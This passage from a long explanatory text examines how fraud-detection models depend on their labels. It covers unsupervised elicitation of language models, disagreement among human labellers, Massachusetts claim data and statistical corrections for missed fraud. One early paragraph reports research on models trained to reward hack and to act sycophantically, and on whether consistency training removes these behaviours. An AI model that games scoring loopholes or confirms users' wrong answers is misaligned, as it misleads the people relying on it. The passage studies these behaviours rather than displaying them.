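If a pretrained model already has the relevant knowledge, another option is to leave out the mistaken teacher. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, June 2025) proposes a method in which a language model generates its own training labels. The procedure starts with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight, then adds or revises one label at a time. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and it penalises contradictions, such as marking two different final answers to the same sum as correct. The researchers then train the model on these labels.

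On two tasks, judging solutions to school mathematics problems and spotting common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on correct labels. On a third, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers, it did clearly better than training on labels from crowd workers. The answer key for that task was the majority vote of four people, while each crowd worker's label was one person's opinion, so the result shows only that this method led to better agreement with a small panel than training on single opinions did.

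A task with a factual answer gives a firmer comparison. The model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. The correct answers came from the bloggers' own statements of their gender. Five human annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time on the test examples and 53.8 per cent on the 48 examples they labelled for training. The method reached 80 per cent, the same as with correct labels, and the model did much worse when trained on the human labels.

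Wen and colleagues also compared the model's labels with others that were equally accurate but wrong at random. The random errors did more harm. The finding that random errors cancel may not hold here because the researchers put the labels directly into the model's prompt, which has room for far fewer examples than an ordinary training set. The researchers suspect that the model's own labels worked better because they fitted its existing understanding of the task.

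The method fails if the model does not already associate the task with the right concept. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. Fraud is a more familiar concept, but a language model's concept of fraud might consist largely of the red flags that adjusters already use.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of related methods under less favourable conditions. They did not test Wen and colleagues' exact procedure, but they included one that needs less computation and that earlier work had found about equally accurate. They also tried training models on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that what the models learned would carry over to hard ones. None of the methods was reliable under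 all the conditions tested.

Conspicuous features unrelated to the truth were one difficulty for the methods. When the researchers added a character who agreed at random with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points. When the researchers used the prompt to ask whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

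Detection is also harder when the cases of interest are rare, which should concern anyone looking for fraud. In one experiment, models had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were 99 or 100 per cent safe. No method that learned from these unbalanced examples ranked a random malicious example above a random safe one more than 75 per cent of the time. A method that learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers was larger reached 87 per cent with a large language model, but only 67 per cent with a smaller one.

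The methods also gave overconfident answers to questions with no factual answer, such as whether a political policy is desirable. Canavan and colleagues warn that all these failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use the methods where they have no correct labels to check against.

Many label-free methods reward a model for agreeing with itself, which removes inconsistent errors more readily than consistent ones. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes in a task's scoring, and two of them did so in 80 per cent of runs. But the methods tended to increase sycophancy, which here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a sum. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42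 per cent of runs.

Africa and Mani expected consistency to strengthen behaviour that stays the same across prompts and samples, and to weaken behaviour that varies. But in their follow-up tests, much of the reduction came from retraining a model on its own output, without selecting the most consistent answers. Even so, the results give no reason to expect that a model's agreement with itself will expose a mistake it makes every time.

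### Asking for a fact or for a verdict

Labels can also differ because the people who supplied them were answering different questions. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four sets of rules, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of online workers saw an image or comment and said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. Another group saw the rule and said whether the item broke it, then marked the features that were their reasons. Each set of rules had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group labelled each item.

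The two groups' answers should match, because an item breaks the rule if it has any of the three features. But the reports from people who identified only features implied more violations than other people found when judging violations directly. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the people who reported features about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference.

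The researchers then trained one model on each set of labels and tested both on direct judgements of new items. The model trained on feature labels was less accurate and found too many violations. On average, it lost as much accuracy as adding 20 to 40 per cent label noise to the training data would cause. For forum comments, switching from feature labels to direct judgements improved accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while keeping the feature labels and using a larger model improved it by only 2.1 per cent.

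Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. They treated direct judgements as the correct answers in their experiment, so they could count the model's extra violations as errors. An insurer can't assume that direct judgements are correct, because whether a claim is fraudulent does not depend on how anyone asks the question. If investigators hesitate to accuse claimants, their verdicts may produce fewer false accusations but more missed fraud than labels built from a list of red flags. The participants were online workers applying invented rules, and professional investigators may behave differently.

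The experiment nonetheless complicates the idea, drawn from Dawes's work, that investigators should record what they observed as well as their verdict. For 11 of the 12 features, people who had to decide whether an item broke a rule were less likely to report the feature than people who only described the item. An investigator who has to justify an accusation may likewise record fewer red flags than a colleague who only describes the same file.

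## Insurance claim files: what models of expert suspicion reproduce

Claims experts who read the same files often suspect different people. Derrig cites an exercise published in 1995 in which four sets of coders looked for signs of fraud in Massachusetts injury claims. Each set suspected between 5 and 10 per cent of the claims, but no claim was suspected by all four.

What we can infer about the coders from this depends on how many files they read. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 claims were fraudulent, and each set of coders missed 40 per cent of the frauds and wrongly suspected 2 per cent of the honest claimants. Each set would suspect 49 claims, or about 5 per cent. If their errors were independent, about 13 per cent of the frauds (0.6⁴), or six or seven claims, would be caught by all four sets. Finding no such claims in 1,000 files would suggest that the coders were much worse than assumed here,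 or that they had different ideas of what fraud looks like. In a sample of 100 files the expected number is less than one, so finding none would be weak evidence of either. Derrig concludes that expert opinion on a sample of claims can at most identify suspected fraud and abuse.

### Noise audits

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman measured a related kind of disagreement, in which professionals who ought to give the same answer give different ones. He called it noise. *Noise*, a 2016 article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, begins with a customer of a financial services firm who accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. Staff in both offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but their quotes differed so much that the customer went to a competitor.

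In a noise audit, an organisation deliberately gives the same realistic cases to many employees and compares the amounts they propose. For each pair of employees, the auditor divides the difference between the two amounts by their average. In an example from Jason Collins, who summarises the article on his blog, prices of $200 and $400 are $200 apart and average $300, so they differ by about 67 per cent. The noise score for a decision is the average of these percentages across all pairs. Collins reports that the scores for ten decisions at two financial organisations ranged from 34 to 70 per cent.

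Kahneman's audit of an insurance company included claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay on a claim. According to *How noisy is your company* in strategy+business, the later book *Noise* gives a median difference of 43 per cent between adjusters' payouts for identical claims. Two adjusters whose figures averaged $10,000 might therefore propose $7,850 and $12,150. Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgements, and the median answer was 10 per cent.

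Kahneman gave a higher figure for claims staff, "like 58 percent", in an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), but he was speaking from memory and may have had a different average in mind. The median difference between the company's underwriters, who set the price of cover, was 55 per cent. But their cases had little in common with motor claims. Kahneman says in another part of the interview, reproduced in Thingfinder's *So that's noise and you find variability* (2018), that the underwriters were pricing expensive policies that insured financial firms against fraud.

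These audits concerned amounts of money, and nobody asked the adjusters whether a claimant was lying. But they make it hard to assume that an insurer's staff are interchangeable, as a modeller does when putting all their verdicts in one column headed "fraud". Kahneman also said in the interview that averaging 12 underwriters' assessments of the same risk would eliminate the noise and leave the bias. This slightly overstates the effect, since averaging 12 independent errors reduces their typical size to about 29 per cent of what it was, but it describes well what happens when a model learns from many adjusters.

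### From 17,274 referrals to 293 prosecutions

Suspicion also differs greatly from proof. Derrig illustrates this with records from the Insurance Fraud Bureau of Massachusetts, which investigates suspected fraud and sends cases to prosecutors. Between 1991 and 2000 the bureau received 17,274 referrals from insurers, government and the public. About 85 per cent concerned motor insurance or workers' compensation.

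| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals received | 17,274 | 100% |
| Referrals accepted | 6,684 | 39% |
| Cases formed from accepted referrals | 3,349 | 39% |
| Cases closed without prosecution | 2,084 | 24% |
| Cases sent for prosecution | 552 | 6% |
| Prosecutions completed | 293 | 3% |
| Estimated guilty verdicts or equivalent | 249 | 3% |
| Prosecutions pending | 119 | 1% |
| Derrig's estimate of fraud (the last two rows added) | 368 | 4% |

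The table switches from counting referrals to counting cases, and a case combined two referrals on average. The 17,274 referrals therefore correspond to about 8,637 cases. The figure of 3,349 is 39 per cent of those cases, though only 19 per cent of the referrals. The figure of 368 is about 4 per cent of the cases, which gives Derrig's ratio of roughly 25 suspected frauds for each provable one. Dividing 17,274 by 368 would give 47 to 1, but that compares referrals with cases.

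Some of the other 24 out of 25 suspects may still have committed fraud. The bureau did not accept most referrals, possibly because of thin evidence or limited staff. Derrig's table describes the 2,084 cases closed without prosecution as "no fraud", but a prosecutor can also lack the evidence to convict a guilty person. His estimate of 368 frauds, however, may be too high because it counts every pending prosecution as a fraud.

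The funnel is more useful for showing how much the choice of label matters. If a modeller used referral to the bureau as the label, about 25 times as many cases would count as fraud as under Derrig's strict definition. Derrig applies the same ratio to a commonly quoted estimate, which he calls unsupported, that 10 per cent of claims are fraudulent. He argues that even if people did suspect 10 per cent of claims, less than half of 1 per cent of all claims would be criminal fraud. He assumes that those suspicions would turn out to be correct as often as the ones people reported to the bureau, and he leaves out any fraud that nobody suspected.

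### One manager's rating and five definitions of fraud

Viaene, Derrig and colleagues (2002), in *A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Classification Techniques*, trained a range of models on expert suspicion and said so explicitly. Their data came from 1,399 Massachusetts personal injury protection claims for accidents in 1993. This cover pays regardless of who caused the accident.

A senior claims manager had reviewed each closed file and rated it for suspicion of fraud, from zero (no suspicion) to ten. Each file also had a verbal category: probably legitimate, excessive treatment only, one of two kinds of suspected opportunistic fraud, or suspected planned fraud. Viaene and colleagues turned these assessments into a yes-or-no label in five ways.

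| What counts as suspicious | Claims | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 1 or more | 601 | 42.96% |
| Rating of 4 or more | 396 | 28.31% |
| Rating of 7 or more | 123 | 8.79% |
| Any category except "probably legitimate" | 504 | 36.03% |
| Suspected opportunistic or planned fraud | 228 | 16.30% |

The numbers of claims are calculated from the published shares. "Fraud" in these files could be nearly five times as common under one definition as under another, even with the same judgments about each claim. By comparison, Massachusetts insurers were refusing about 1 per cent of injury claims, which would be 14 claims in a sample of this size.

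Experts in the field usually set the cut-off at a rating of 4 or more. This covers 396 claims, but only 228 claims in all were categorised verbally as suspected fraud. At least 168 of the 396, or 42 per cent, were therefore in the categories "probably legitimate" or "excessive treatment only". Some of these claimants may have had genuine injuries but visited a chiropractor too often. An insurer may well want to examine such claims, but a model trained on this label would learn to flag padded bills as well as fraud.

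Viaene and colleagues wanted a tool for screening claims early, so they gave their models only information that normally arrives soon after a claim. One set of models received 25 red flags, each recorded as present or absent. Another set also received facts such as the claimant's age, the delays before reporting and treatment, ambulance charges, and whether the claimant had a lawyer. The manager, however, had read the complete file, including the later medical treatment. Some disagreement between model and manager was therefore inevitable, even if the manager's judgement was perfectly consistent.

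### Accuracy and the ROC curve

Viaene and colleagues tested each model with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the claims into ten groups, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had used every group for testing. Their accuracy formula compares each prediction with the claim's "true target", which in this study is the manager's assessment, so all the figures that follow measure agreement with the manager.

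They compared seven types of model, including logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks. With the fuller set of features and a cut-off of 4, logistic regression matched the label on 79.2 per cent of claims, and the best neural network on 78.8 per cent. A rule that called every claim unsuspicious would have matched 71.7 per cent of the labels, so the models were useful, but less so than their agreement rates alone suggest.

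With a cut-off of 7, logistic regression matched the label on 90.7 per cent of claims, and the rule that never flags a claim matched it on 91.2 per cent. If a vendor says its software matches an insurer's human referrals 91 per cent of the time, a buyer should ask how often the insurer refers claims. Even a much better match would show only that the software reproduces the judgement of the people who make the referrals.

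Viaene and colleagues also used the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to avoid depending on one cut-off for the model's score. The curve shows the share of suspicious claims and the share of unsuspicious claims that the model flags as the cut-off is lowered from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen suspicious claim a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuspicious one. Guessing gives an area of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

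| What counts as suspicious | Always answering "no": agreement | Logistic regression: agreement | Logistic regression: ROC area | Best neural network: ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 1 or more | 57.0% | 79.5% | 0.865 | 0.864 |
| Rating of 4 or more | 71.7% | 79.2% | 0.865 | 0.866 |
| Rating of 7 or more | 91.2% | 90.7% | 0.831 | 0.838 |
| Not "probably legitimate" | 64.0% | 79.7% | 0.882 | 0.885 |
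| Suspected fraud only | 83.7% | 83.4% | 0.845 | 0.852 |

The ROC areas show that the models had learned something even for the definitions where they did no better than always answering "no". With a rating of 7 or more as the label, logistic regression ranked a claim that had the label above one that didn't about 83 per cent of the time. That could help an SIU decide which files to open first, if the manager's suspicions were sound.

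The additional facts about the claim made a large difference. At the usual cut-off of 4, adding them to the red flags raised the ROC area for logistic regression from 0.775 to 0.865. Viaene and colleagues take this as a good reason for insurers to collect more than red flags, which it is if the goal is to predict suspicion. But if the manager tended to distrust claimants who had lawyers, for instance, recording who had a lawyer would improve the model's score whether or not those claimants were more likely to lie.

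### Why logistic regression did as well as a neural network

Logistic regression is a linear model, so it relies on a weighted sum of the features, while a neural network can also learn that a feature matters only in combination with others. That ability hardly helped here, as no neural network outperformed logistic regression by a statistically significant margin under any of the definitions. Among support vector machines, another type of model, a simple linear version also did as well as a more flexible one.

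One plausible reason is that adjusters judge claims by adding up warning signs. Insurers taught them to recognise suspicious combinations of red flags, and keeping a rough mental tally of those flags is close to computing a weighted sum. Linear models had also imitated Goldberg's clinicians fairly well.

Viaene and colleagues suggested that the linearity in their results might describe how experts make decisions and what fraudulent behaviour they can perceive. They said the results did not mean that insurance fraud itself was a simple, linear problem, because the models' task was to mimic expert suspicion, and there is a consensus that experts detect only a small part of existing fraud.

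Suppose a fraud ring buys new policies and submits unusually complete paperwork. Neither is worrying alone, since new policies are common and good paperwork is normally reassuring, but the two together nearly always mean fraud. A manager who has never noticed this will give the ring's claims low suspicion ratings. A neural network trained on those ratings could represent the combination, but nothing in them would lead it to do so. It would learn the manager's weighted sum and perform no better than logistic regression.

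The data may also explain the tie. There were only 1,399 claims, and with a cut-off of 7 each model had about 110 suspicious examples to learn from. The researchers had removed three flags that appeared in five or fewer claims, because rare features make a model unstable. Most of the remaining features were yes-or-no values. A flexible model has little chance of learning a rare combination of features from a small table like this, even if the manager used one.

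Verified outcomes for the same claims could help to separate these explanations. Suppose neural networks beat logistic regression at predicting the outcomes but still tied with it at predicting the manager's ratings. The tie on ratings would then be due to the simplicity of the manager's judgement. A tie on both would suggest that the features were too limited, the sample was too small, or fraud really was close to linear. The 2002 study has no verified outcomes, so we cannot tell from it which explanation is right. It also used only one assessment per file, so we cannot know whether a second manager would have agreed with the first more often than the model did.

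Viaene and colleagues mention an earlier Canadian study that used expert suspicion in this way. In that study, published in 2000, Belhadji, Dionne and Tarkhani used probit models, which are closely related to logistic regression, to connect combinations of red flags with suspicious claims. A flag gets a large weight in such a model when it goes with adjusters' suspicion. The weight would be equally large whether the adjusters were right about the flag or had all learned the same mistaken rule.

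Four Massachusetts insurers soon took part in an experiment with such a model, using claims from 1996. The regression model periodically scored open claims and identified some for investigation. Its scores could then influence which claims investigators saw, and so which claims could be found fraudulent.

### Four stand-ins for fraud in one database

A model can be trained to predict what an insurer did about a claim instead of how a manager rated it. Derrig and Francis (2008), in *Distinguishing the Forest from the TREES*, used a far larger Massachusetts database that had no column for suspected fraud. They tried to predict four things that insurers had recorded about 162,761 bodily injury claims, all made against other drivers' insurers after accidents between 1995 and 1997.

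Two of the four labels Derrig and Francis used concern independent medical examinations. An insurer that doubts an injury can send the claimant to a doctor of its choice, at a cost of about $350. One label records whether the insurer requested an examination, and the other whether the result was favourable to the insurer. The remaining two record whether the insurer carried out a special investigation on suspicion of fraud, usually through its SIU, and whether this led it to refuse the claim or settle it for less.

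They compared eight combinations of method and software. The table gives the ROC areas for logistic regression and for TreeNet, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

| Stand-in for fraud | Share of claims | Logistic regression | TreeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical examination requested | 8% | 0.677 | 0.701 |
| Medical examination favourable to the insurer | 4.4% | 0.677 | 0.683 |
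| Special investigation carried out | 7% | 0.612 | 0.643 |
| Special investigation favourable to the insurer | 3.4% | 0.610 | 0.678 |

All four labels were much harder to predict than the manager's rating. No single reason stands out, because the studies differ in many ways. The manager's ratings came from a systematic review of files, while the decisions in the larger database came from many insurers with their own budgets and habits. The studies also differed in the kind of cover and the available features. The higher ROC areas in the earlier study are not evidence that its models were better at finding fraud. A modeller who chose the most predictable label would choose the manager's opinion, which might be the label furthest from the truth.

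Special investigations were harder to predict than medical examinations in all eight comparisons. Insurers use medical examinations mainly for exaggerated injuries and special investigations mainly for outright fraud. Derrig and Francis suggest that their 21 features, which included medical bills and the type of treatment, contained more information about exaggerated injuries than about outright fraud. Treating the four labels as interchangeable measures of "fraud" would hide this difference.

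A favourable result is also an imperfect label for fraud, though it seems closer to the truth than a decision to investigate. About half of the examinations and investigations ended favourably. A medical examination counted as favourable if the claimant refused to attend or did not appear. Someone faking an injury has good reason to stay away, but an honest claimant may also miss the examination because they cannot get time off work. A reduced settlement after an SIU investigation may show only that the claimant preferred a quick payment to a long dispute.

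There is also a less obvious difficulty. Derrig and Francis put claims with an unfavourable result in the same class as claims that nobody had investigated. The probability that a claim has the label "favourable" is therefore

probability of an investigation × probability that an investigation succeeds.

Suppose insurers investigate 20 per cent of late-reported claims, and half of those investigations succeed. They investigate only 2 per cent of claims from a certain garage, but 90 per cent of those investigations succeed. The probabilities of a positive label are then 10 per cent and 1.8 per cent, so a well-trained model ranks the late-reported claims far above the garage's. An SIU looking for its next successful investigation should rank the garage's claims higher, unless the few that were investigated were unusually blatant. In his 2002 survey, Derrig called for a model that estimates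 each claim's chance of a successful investigation. A model trained on these labels does not estimate that chance, because the labels also depend on how insurers choose whom to investigate.

Logistic regression no longer tied for the lead. TreeNet and a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random parts of the data, both did better on all four labels. The random forest had the highest area for predicting special investigations, 0.667 against 0.612 for logistic regression. Derrig and Francis attribute the change from the earlier study to a larger and richer database, different features, or both.

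This weakens but does not refute the idea that claims professionals think in weighted sums. The decision to investigate is also a human judgement, and the more flexible methods predicted it better. But Derrig and Francis ran logistic regression without terms for combinations of features, and some of the features were extremely unevenly distributed. The first medical provider's bill, for example, averaged $2,672 but reached $1.86 million in one claim. In the bankruptcy study that Goldberg reanalysed, rescaling a few uneven financial ratios was enough to reverse the result, and similar rescaling might have narrowed the gap here.

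Flexible models did not always predict well either. One program that combined many trees had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.539 for predicting special investigations, little better than guessing. For favourable medical examinations, the difference between TreeNet and logistic regression was small enough to be due to chance.

Derrig and Francis caution that their models explain closed claims and could not be used unchanged on new ones, because some features, such as the total medical bill, are not fully known until a claim is nearly finished. A feature may even be a consequence of the label. For example, if the insurer stops paying for treatment because of an examination, the bill could be lower, and the model could then use the low bill to "predict" the examination.

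### What the labels record in recent papers

The same issues arise in current research, although some researchers now define their labels more carefully. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) uses machine learning to look for money laundering through insurance claims, and takes its definition of insurance fraud from the Norwegian Penal Code. Its labels come from the final outcome of the insurer's investigations. The paper labels claims that did not lead to a separate money laundering investigation as follows.

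| What happened to the claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The insurer accepted it without investigating | Legitimate |
| Investigators rejected the suspicion of fraud | Legitimate |
| Strong suspicion, but not enough evidence to report | Fraud investigation |
| Strong suspicion and enough evidence to report | Fraud |

The separate class for strong but unproven suspicion improves on a single column headed "fraud" because doubtful files no longer get the same label as well-documented ones. The "fraud" label still records the company's own conclusion that the evidence was good enough to report. The Massachusetts funnel shows how far such a conclusion can be from a conviction. However, that bureau also took referrals from the public, and a Norwegian investigator who has completed an inquiry may well have a stronger case.

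The label "legitimate" covers both claims that an investigator cleared and claims that nobody investigated. The insurer settles 99.9 per cent of claims without an investigation, so out of a million claims, about 1,000 are investigated and the other 999,000 are labelled legitimate by default. A program that called every claim legitimate would agree with at least 99.9 per cent of the labels, so overall agreement would be an almost meaningless measure of success.

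The labels for money laundering depend on two suspicions, first of fraud and then of laundering, because only some fraud investigations lead to a laundering investigation. A criminal who launders money through a policy but whose claims never look fraudulent will therefore be labelled as a legitimate customer. A model trained on these labels can learn to recognise laundering that accompanies suspected fraud, but it has no labelled examples of laundering without suspected fraud.

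*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) treats investigators' verdicts as more reliable, assuming that an insurer can establish fraud with high certainty. It examines how the insurer chooses which claims to investigate. If a model selects claims that resemble past frauds and is then trained on the results, it may never learn to detect other kinds of fraud. The paper describes this as a trade-off between using existing knowledge to catch fraud now and investigating less obvious claims to discover new types. The trade-off would remain even if investigators never made a mistake, because the claims they don't investigate get no labels.

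## Insurance studies of missed fraud and of claims nobody investigated

An insurer's labels leave out fraud that investigators examined but failed to recognise, and fraud in claims that nobody examined. Some researchers have tried to estimate the missed fraud by making assumptions about how labels go wrong, or by having a random sample of claims investigated. Others have tried to rank claims without fraud labels.

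### A logit model that allows for missed frauds

Artís, Ayuso and Guillén (2002), in *Detection of Automobile Insurance Fraud With Discrete Choice Models and Misclassified Claims*, estimated the share of missed frauds from the labels alone. They used 1,995 Spanish motor claims from 1993 to 1996. The insurer had labelled 997 as fraud, often after the claimant admitted it, and 998 as honest. Ayuso and Guillén's short book in Catalan, *El frau a l'assegurança d'automòbil* (2003), gives the equation and the results.

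Their model is logistic regression, which economists call a logit model, with one extra number. Let F be the logistic probability that a claim with given features is truly fraudulent, and m the experts' miss rate. They set the false-accusation rate to zero, reasoning that nobody can detect a fraud that did not happen. The formula for the label probability then becomes

probability of a "fraud" label = (1 − m) × F.

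A claim labelled fraud adds log[(1 − m) × F] to the log-likelihood, and a claim labelled honest adds log[1 − (1 − m) × F]. Fitting the model means finding the value of m and the feature weights that maximise the total. If m is zero, this is the same as minimising the ordinary log loss.

The labels can determine m only because the model fixes the shape of F. A logistic curve approaches 1 as warning signs accumulate. If the share of "fraud" labels levels off at 0.95 among the most suspicious claims, the model attributes the remaining 0.05 to missed frauds. This estimate, like the earlier one based on the highest score, is wrong if the true probability of fraud also levels off below 1.

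Claims that are unlikely to be fraudulent provide almost no information about m. If investigators miss 40 per cent of frauds, true probabilities of 1 and 2 per cent become label probabilities of 0.6 and 1.2 per cent, and an ordinary logit model with a lower constant would fit those almost equally well. The method therefore needs many claims that are very likely to be fraudulent. It also assumes that investigators miss the same share of every kind of fraud.

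The estimate of m was 0.047, with a p-value of 0.043. But adding m improved the log-likelihood only from −1022.378 to −1021.331. A likelihood-ratio test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.15, or 0.07 if the test allows for m never being negative. The evidence that this insurer missed any fraud in these files is therefore weaker than the published p-value suggests.

### What the 5 per cent is a share of

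*Fraud Detection Using a Multinomial Logit Model With Missing Information* (Caudill, Ayuso and Guillen, 2005) reports that 5 per cent of fraudulent claims go undetected. Ayuso and Guillén's book describes the figure as 4.7 per cent of the files believed to be free of fraud, and a speech printed in the same book refers to at least 5 per cent of paid claims. The paper's equation defines the figure, m, as the probability that a true fraud has the label "honest", so it is a share of the true frauds in the sample.

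The choice hardly matters in this sample. If the 997 labelled frauds were 95.3 per cent of all frauds, there were about 1,046 frauds, and 49 of them were labelled honest. That is 4.9 per cent of the 998 claims labelled honest.

The choice matters a great deal across an insurer's whole business, where claims labelled honest far outnumber those labelled fraud. Suppose an insurer has labelled 1,000 of its 100,000 claims as fraud. If it misses 4.7 per cent of frauds, it has missed 49. If 4.9 per cent of the claims it labelled honest are fraudulent, it has missed about 4,860, or 83 per cent of all frauds.

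The larger figure would be right if the 998 honest claims were a random sample of all claims labelled honest. But Ayuso and Guillén describe the data as files in which someone had confirmed that fraud was present or absent, so the honest claims were probably not typical of claims paid without question. The 5 per cent is an estimate for a specially assembled sample, and an insurer cannot use it as the overall share of fraud it misses.

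Allowing for missed frauds changed individual predictions only slightly. In Ayuso and Guillén's worked example, a 30-year-old driver accepts the blame for an accident and gives a suspicious account of it. The reported probability of fraud is 61.1 per cent under the ordinary model and 63.2 per cent under the corrected one. Recalculating from their coefficients shows that 63.2 per cent is the probability of a "fraud" label, (1 − m) × F. The corrected probability of fraud itself, F, is 66.3 per cent.

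### Which honest labels are wrong

Caudill and colleagues reanalysed the Spanish claims with a logit model that allows for missing information. They showed that both their model and the earlier one can estimate how likely a particular label is to be wrong. In the earlier model, the probability that a claim labelled honest is really fraudulent follows from Bayes' rule:

probability of fraud = m × F / [1 − (1 − m) × F].

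With m at 0.047, this probability is 0.5 per cent when F is 0.10, 8 per cent when F is 0.66 and 47 per cent when F is 0.95. An insurer could use these figures to decide whether reopening a file is worth the cost. Ranking files by this probability gives the same order as ranking them by F, because the probability always rises with F. A staged collision with flawless paperwork would have a low F and stay near the bottom of the list.

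*Fraud detection by a multinomial model* (2020) also aims to separate honest claims from undetected fraud. This requires distinguishing three kinds of claim (honest, detected fraud and undetected fraud) using only two labels.

The model with a constant miss rate, m, assumes that undetected fraud is the same fraction of detected fraud, m / (1 − m), for every kind of claim. If 6 per cent of late-reported claims are labelled "fraud", another 0.3 per cent are undetected frauds when m is 0.047, and another 4 per cent when m is 0.40. A different assumption would give different estimates. Ayuso and Guillén acknowledge that their methods do not cover frauds so unusual that even a careful investigation would probably miss them. They recommend that insurers also investigate a random sample of the claims that show no warning signs.

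### What a random audit adds

An insurer can find fraud only in the claims it investigates. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, and a rule sends 500 of them to its investigators. It also investigates 200 claims picked at random from the other 9,500. For simplicity, assume that an investigation always correctly determines whether a claim is fraudulent.

| Claims | Number | Investigated | Frauds found | Frauds actually present |
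|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the rule | 500 | 500 | 150 | 150 |
| Not selected by the rule | 9,500 | 200 | 4 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 700 | 154 | 340 |

The 500 investigations show that 30 per cent of the claims selected by the rule are fraudulent. The insurer cannot tell from them how much fraud the rule misses, because they did not cover the other claims. If the rule selects late-reported claims, the insurer also cannot tell whether late reporting is a sign of fraud, because all 500 claims were reported late.

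The random sample makes both comparisons possible. Four frauds in 200 claims is a rate of 2 per cent, which implies 190 frauds among the 9,500. Adding the 150 that the rule caught gives 340 frauds, so the rule misses 56 per cent of them. This estimate is rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2 per cent rate runs from about 0.5 to 5 per cent, so the rule might miss anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of all fraud.

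The random sample lets the insurer estimate the fraud rate without guessing how to treat the claims nobody investigated. Counting all those claims as honest gives a rate of 1.5 per cent, while using only the 700 investigated claims gives 22 per cent. The true rate is 3.4 per cent, which the insurer can estimate by counting each randomly investigated claim 47.5 times, since those 200 claims represent 9,500.

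Four frauds are enough for a rough estimate of the total but far too few to train a model on. At a rate of 2 per cent, finding 100 frauds would take about 5,000 random investigations. Random selection also does not correct the investigators' mistakes. If they missed 40 per cent of the frauds they examined, they would find 2.4 of the four on average, and the estimated rate would fall to 1.2 per cent.

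Pinquet, Ayuso and Guillén (2007) applied this idea to real data in *Selection bias and auditing policies for insurance claims*. According to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, they proposed a way to correct for selection bias, using a data set in which an insurer had investigated some claims at random.

Random investigations are especially useful when adjusters act on something the data do not record. Suppose a group of claims have identical recorded features, but 10 per cent of the claimants sounded evasive on the telephone. Half of the evasive claimants and 2 per cent of the others are lying, so the group's fraud rate is 6.8 per cent. If adjusters investigate only the evasive claimants, half of the investigated claims will be fraudulent, and a model trained on them will give every claim in the group a score of 0.50. Adjusting for the recorded features cannot help,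 because they are the same for every claim. A random sample of the group would show a rate close to 6.8 per cent.

The alternative is to model the decision to investigate alongside the fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* cites 2024 work by Barton and colleagues that did this for accounting fraud, using one equation for investigation and another for fraud. Such a model has to assume how the unrecorded influences on investigation are related to those on fraud, an assumption that a random audit makes unnecessary.

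### Letting a model choose which claims to investigate

Many insurers now use a model's scores to choose which claims to investigate, then update the model with the results. The 2025 paper examines whether such a model eventually learns the true relationship between features and fraud. In the paper, a method of choosing claims is "consistent" if the model's estimates settle on the correct values as investigations accumulate.

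The paper shows mathematically that the insurer can update its model with the same formulas it would use for randomly chosen claims, as long as the choice of the next claim to investigate depends only on earlier results. But correct formulas are not enough if the investigated claims are too similar.

The paper demonstrates this with a simulation in which each claim has two features between 0 and 1, and both have a true weight of 1. Always investigating the claim with the highest score meant choosing one with both features equal to 1. The results of those investigations depend only on the sum of the two weights, which is 2, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit them as well as the correct weights do. After 1,000 investigations in each of 50 runs, the estimates had settled around wrong values.

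The proposed remedy is to choose claims at random, with probability proportional to their scores. If three claims scored 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the insurer would investigate the first 60 per cent of the time and the third 10 per cent. In the same simulation, this strategy recovered the correct weights. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that a strategy is consistent if the investigated claims keep varying enough for the model to separate the effects of the features.

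This variety reduces the amount of fraud found. In the example of 10,000 claims, suppose the insurer's model correctly gives the claims selected by the rule a score of 0.30 and the rest a score of 0.02. Choosing 700 claims in proportion to these scores would send about 390 investigations to the low-scoring group, because that group is so large. The insurer would find about 100 frauds, compared with 154 if it investigated all 500 high-scoring claims and 200 of the others. But it would have nearly twice as many investigated claims from the group it knows least about.

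Conditions in the simulation are also much more favourable than in insurance. Every simulated claim had at least a 50 per cent chance of being fraudulent, the model had the right mathematical form, and each investigation revealed whether the claim was fraudulent. As the paper points out, testing the strategies on real claims would require a sample that an insurer had chosen at random and investigated.

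### PRIDIT: scoring claims without fraud labels

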